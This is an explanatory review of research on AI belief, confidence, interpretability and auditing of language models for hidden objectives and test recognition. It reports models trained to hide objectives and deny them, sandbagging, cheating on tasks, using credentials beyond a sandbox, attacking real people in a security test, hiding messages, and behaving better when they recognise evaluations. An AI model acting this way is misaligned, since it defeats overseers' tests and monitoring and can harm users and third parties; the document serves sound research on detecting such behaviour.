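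Keeling and Street also doubt the usual ways of measuring confidence. When a model says it is 75% confident, the number it gives depends partly on chance. Researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens. A model that picks "True" over "False" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it 90% of the time at 0.5 and 63% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street suggest that 1 may be the natural choice, because developers typically use it in training, but they see no established reason why the frequencies at that temperature should match the model's confidence.

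Reading the output probabilities directly avoids the randomness of sampling, but these are probabilities of tokens rather than claims. After the question "Who directed *Fight Club*?", a model might split its probability between "David" and "Fincher", although both could begin an answer naming the same person.

Smolin and Wilder answer part of this criticism. They treat each answer as an imperfect measurement of z and show that, in capable models, a stated probability predicts decisions about the same case. This would be hard to explain if the stated probability were unrelated to whatever produces the decisions. Keeling and Street's doubt about whether credences exist is harder to resolve, because they require an inner state that causes behaviour, and a successful prediction does not identify one.

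### Recording a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief, desire and degree of confidence. Finding which concepts are active is not enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing an instruction to kill humans or one not to kill them. Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one.

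Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging. A thought logger would take a full description of a system's computation and produce a running list of its attitudes. In a game of chess, the list might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers uses "attitude" broadly enough that even a thermostat can have a goal.

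Present methods fall well short of this. In one experiment, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed only some of the behaviour that a belief about the tower would explain. Researchers also usually have to choose a proposition and train a probe for it, so they will not find a belief they did not think to look for.

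Chalmers describes one partial solution by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who trained separate probes for names and countries and another to work out which name goes with which country. Together these can recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a probe trained for that statement. The method covers only a few kinds of statement, and it does not show whether the model believes a recovered statement, wants it to be true or only supposes it.

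### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial and plan the defence on that basis. This acceptance guides what the lawyer does, applies to many subjects and has to be reasonably coherent, so a similar state in a model could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's list of criteria for belief.

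A belief should respond to evidence but stay much the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance can depend on the stakes. For example, a lawyer who accepts a client's innocence in court might not rely on it when choosing a babysitter. Telling the two apart requires observing how a model treats the same claim in varied situations, with the evidence changed in some and the stakes in others. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences does not provide this comparison.

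Friedman and Duede therefore want research on mental states to start from behaviour in a wide range of contexts. For language models, this means varying the instructions, the kind of request, the earlier conversation and the tools available. Their example comes from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field, and researchers had studied these fish using signals that covered the whole body. The researchers realised that hunting involved much narrower signals only after watching the fish catch prey. Using narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the fish's nervous system that they would otherwise have missed.

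Smolin and Wilder's experiment partly does what Friedman and Duede ask for. It keeps the evidence about a patient fixed while changing the odds of a bet or the penalty for a mistake, and in the strongest models a single number still predicts the decisions. This fits belief better than an acceptance that shifts with the stakes. But the experiment is a mild test, because the stakes were just points or penalties described in a prompt.

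Their objection applies only to how researchers have used probes so far. Researchers could run a probe during an experiment like Smolin and Wilder's, raising the stakes in some prompts and adding new medical evidence in others. If the probe's reading changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, and editing the activations it reads changed the model's decisions to match, the state would look much more like a belief than an acceptance.

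## Hidden objectives and models that recognise tests

Different objectives can produce the same behaviour. A language model might answer well in order to help the user or because good answers serve some other aim. An objective here is an internal representation of an outcome that the model uses to steer its output towards that outcome. It is hidden if the model does not disclose it when asked and ordinary conversations do not make it obvious. Researchers have planted hidden objectives in models and asked others to look for them, to find out how well people can detect them.

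### An objective that researchers planted

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The planted objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They invented 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on fictional documents about them. They then trained the model to exploit most of them in its answers and not to admit this when questioned.

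The model also exploited biases it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that one objective, pleasing reward models, caused many separate habits. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that documents describing a behaviour can be enough to make a model adopt it, so this model might have learned some of its habits separately.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams noticed odd answers, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that researchers can try to label.

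The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, and the fourth team had neither, so the result doesn't establish that internal evidence is better than behavioural evidence. Training data are evidence about a model's history rather than its behaviour or activations, and *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, lists analysing them as a separate way of auditing a model. The data were unusually revealing in this case because they included documents that explicitly described the biases. A developer looking for an objective that had arisen by accident would have no such documents. To measure what internal access contributed, the researchers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

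### Audits of 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison, because their investigator never saw the training data. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models.

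The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses described the planted behaviour, which is a generous standard.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools were all behavioural. In each, an additional language model wrote many varied prompts, and the investigator read the target's outputs. Success rose to 58.0% when the target continued plain text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message instead of a reply, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the first words of the target's answer. Without the additional model's prompts, the same techniques did no better than conversation.

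Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which pushed activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3% because models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued these false confessions.

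Results for individual behaviours varied widely. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one version, the investigator exposed this in one of 16 attempts through conversation alone, eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with a model trained to describe activations in words, and 15 with each of two behavioural tools. None of the internal tools helped to expose the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, but having the target write users' messages exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 on another. The target tended to invent users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed this up.

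This comparison is also confounded, because several of the internal tools read activations on a fixed set of 50 generic prompts, while the best behavioural tools used prompts that the investigator could help to direct. A state that matters only when the user works at Anthropic may not show up in the activations while the model answers a generic question. The investigator also failed to use some of the internal evidence it had. For models that cheated on impossible programming problems, sparse autoencoders revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding.

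Internal methods have done better in other work. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Julian Minder and others in which a program compared a model's activations before and after additional training. The program identified the subject of that training much more accurately than questioning the model did. But narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces in the activations, and an objective that developed gradually might not leave such traces.

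Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Behavioural methods have trouble detecting it because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have given the right one. The UK AI Security Institute tried ten detection methods in 2025, and according to Sheshadri and colleagues, behavioural access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

These audits all require investigators to identify what a model does or aims at. An investigator can correctly report that a model flatters people without showing that it represents flattery as a goal, because a habit of flattering would produce the same conversations.

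### What passing a test excludes

In an audit with a planted behaviour, the researchers know there is something to find. A developer testing a new model does not know this, and has to decide what it means if the tests find nothing. Passing a finite set of tests rules out only the hypotheses under which the model would certainly fail at least one of them. If a hypothesis makes failure only probable, passing is evidence against it, and the more probable the failure, the stronger the evidence.

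Suppose a model passes 100 tests, each of which gives it an opportunity to pursue a hidden objective. Suppose also that a model with such an objective takes half of its opportunities in tests it doesn't recognise and none in tests it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, its chance of passing all 100 is (1 − (1 − r)/2)¹⁰⁰. The figures in the table are invented and assume that the tests are independent.

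| Hypothesis | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden objective | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden objective, recognises no tests | 50% | About 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Hidden objective, recognises half the tests | 75% | About 1 in 3 trillion |
| Hidden objective, recognises 96% of tests | 98% | 13% |
| Hidden objective, recognises every test | 100% | 100% |

The result nearly eliminates the second and third hypotheses. It makes the fourth about seven and a half times less likely relative to the first, and it does not count against the fifth. More tests of the same kind would not change that, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many opportunities the model classifies as real.

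The fifth hypothesis resembles T*, the contrived rival to the atomic theory, but a developer would be wrong to dismiss it as Devitt dismisses T*. Sheshadri and colleagues have built models that behave differently in special circumstances, including one that hides messages in its output only when it believes it is producing training data. The hypothesis is difficult to test only because anything a tester sets up is a test. It still makes different predictions from its rivals about ordinary use, so records of what a model does for real users can count against it.

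A model can also pass many tests without recognising them as tests, simply because none of them covers the situation in which its hidden objective matters. UK AISI's report on testing several Claude models for sabotage listed as weaknesses both the limited number of scenarios and the models' ability to tell that they were being evaluated.

Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. The newer model also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.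 The drop could therefore come from better training or from better recognition of tests.

A similar disagreement followed an incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 attacked real people during a UK AISI security test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

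### Recognition in words and in activations

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". They measure it by reading the model's written reasoning and by looking for signs of it in the model's activations.

The highest figures come from models' written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an evaluation. Testers can therefore rarely assume that the idea never came up. This does not mean that the model identified 96% of tests, as in the fourth hypothesis in the table, because a model can consider a possibility without accepting it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near American levels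 within months.

A model's written remarks about being tested can overstate how often it recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being in a test about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them, not to a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

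A model may also write that a situation is simulated when it has good evidence that it is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even if the model has written that nothing is real.

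A model's failure to mention a test is also unreliable evidence that it hasn't recognised one. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5 in June 2026 that its awareness of evaluation was "not always verbalized", and models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网 on UK AISI's December report, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this could presumably also work out that it is being tested without writing that down. Its written output would then be a poor guide to its computation, as Claude's description of how it adds is.

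Anthropic therefore also looks in the activations for signs that a model recognises a test. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale, on which a score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The evidence reached this level in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

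The figures of 43% and 96% are compatible because they come from different tests and the internal measure is stricter. It requires recognition to have influenced a choice, which is close to Harding's condition of Use. But the judge infers this influence from readings, and what a reading describes may fit a choice without having caused it. As cheema objects, the figure also does not show whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

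### Experiments that change recognition

The simplest way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment using a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

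The experiment covered one task, and peralice calls the results tentative. The added line may also have hinted at what the testers wanted. But another finding supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 cheated only about 10% of the time on a set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, a third as often as Opus 5.5. It still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, so its low rate on the designed tasks was a poor guide to its behaviour on that one.

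Telling a model about a test changes the prompt as well as what the model registers. Researchers can avoid changing the prompt by changing the model's activations instead. In *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add optional labels called type hints to its code only when it recognised an evaluation. They then added a pattern to its activations that was meant to suppress this recognition. With the pattern added, the model wrote code as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a cue that it had learned to associate with tests. The researchers had computed the pattern from the model as it was before this training, so they did not need to know what the training had changed.

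Type hints are harmless, and the researchers here knew how the model behaved outside tests, which they wouldn't know for an ordinary model. When Anthropic suppressed similar patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases, which suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic repeated the approach with Mythos Preview.

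Such experiments need controls, because changing activations can make a model behave worse simply by disrupting it. Researchers can estimate this disruption by applying random patterns of the same strength. If behaviour stays the same, recognising the test may have had no effect on it, or the researchers may have suppressed only part of what the model uses to recognise tests.

### Objectives that would never show

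One could object that this suspicion goes too far. If a model would behave well in every circumstance, it is unclear what it adds to say that the model has a bad objective, because a state that would never alter behaviour hardly counts as an objective.

The reply is right about objectives, and its point follows from Harding's condition of Use. A model trained on Marks and colleagues' documents might have no tendency to exploit the biases. Its activations may well still carry information about reward models and how to get high scores from them, and a sparse autoencoder might find a feature for this. The model would then represent the objective without having it. So the reply is a useful warning against concluding from a worrying feature that the model has a worrying goal.

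It is much less help to someone who relies on passed tests, because an objective that has not altered behaviour so far could still do so in other situations. The model that quietly favours Russia's interests behaves well as long as people ask it about cooking, but its preference would show in a discussion of foreign policy, even if no such discussion ever took place.

An objective can also have no visible effect on behaviour because a stronger one always overrides it. A man who longs to smoke may never light a cigarette because he cares more about his health, but he might smoke if he stopped caring about it. In a model, researchers could try to weaken the stronger objective by changing activations, as they do with test recognition. The reply is therefore most plausible if "every circumstance" includes interventions inside the network, which no purely behavioural test covers.

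The more specific a claim about a hidden objective is, the more easily good behaviour can refute it. If someone claims that a model puts chocolate in every recipe, one recipe without chocolate refutes the claim. If they claim that it exploits biases whenever it does not suspect a test, testers can look at real conversations or suppress the suspicion. But the claim that a model has some objective that it will pursue on some occasion does not predict failure on any particular test. Passing tests therefore hardly counts against this claim, though anyone who makes it still has to give a reason to believe it.
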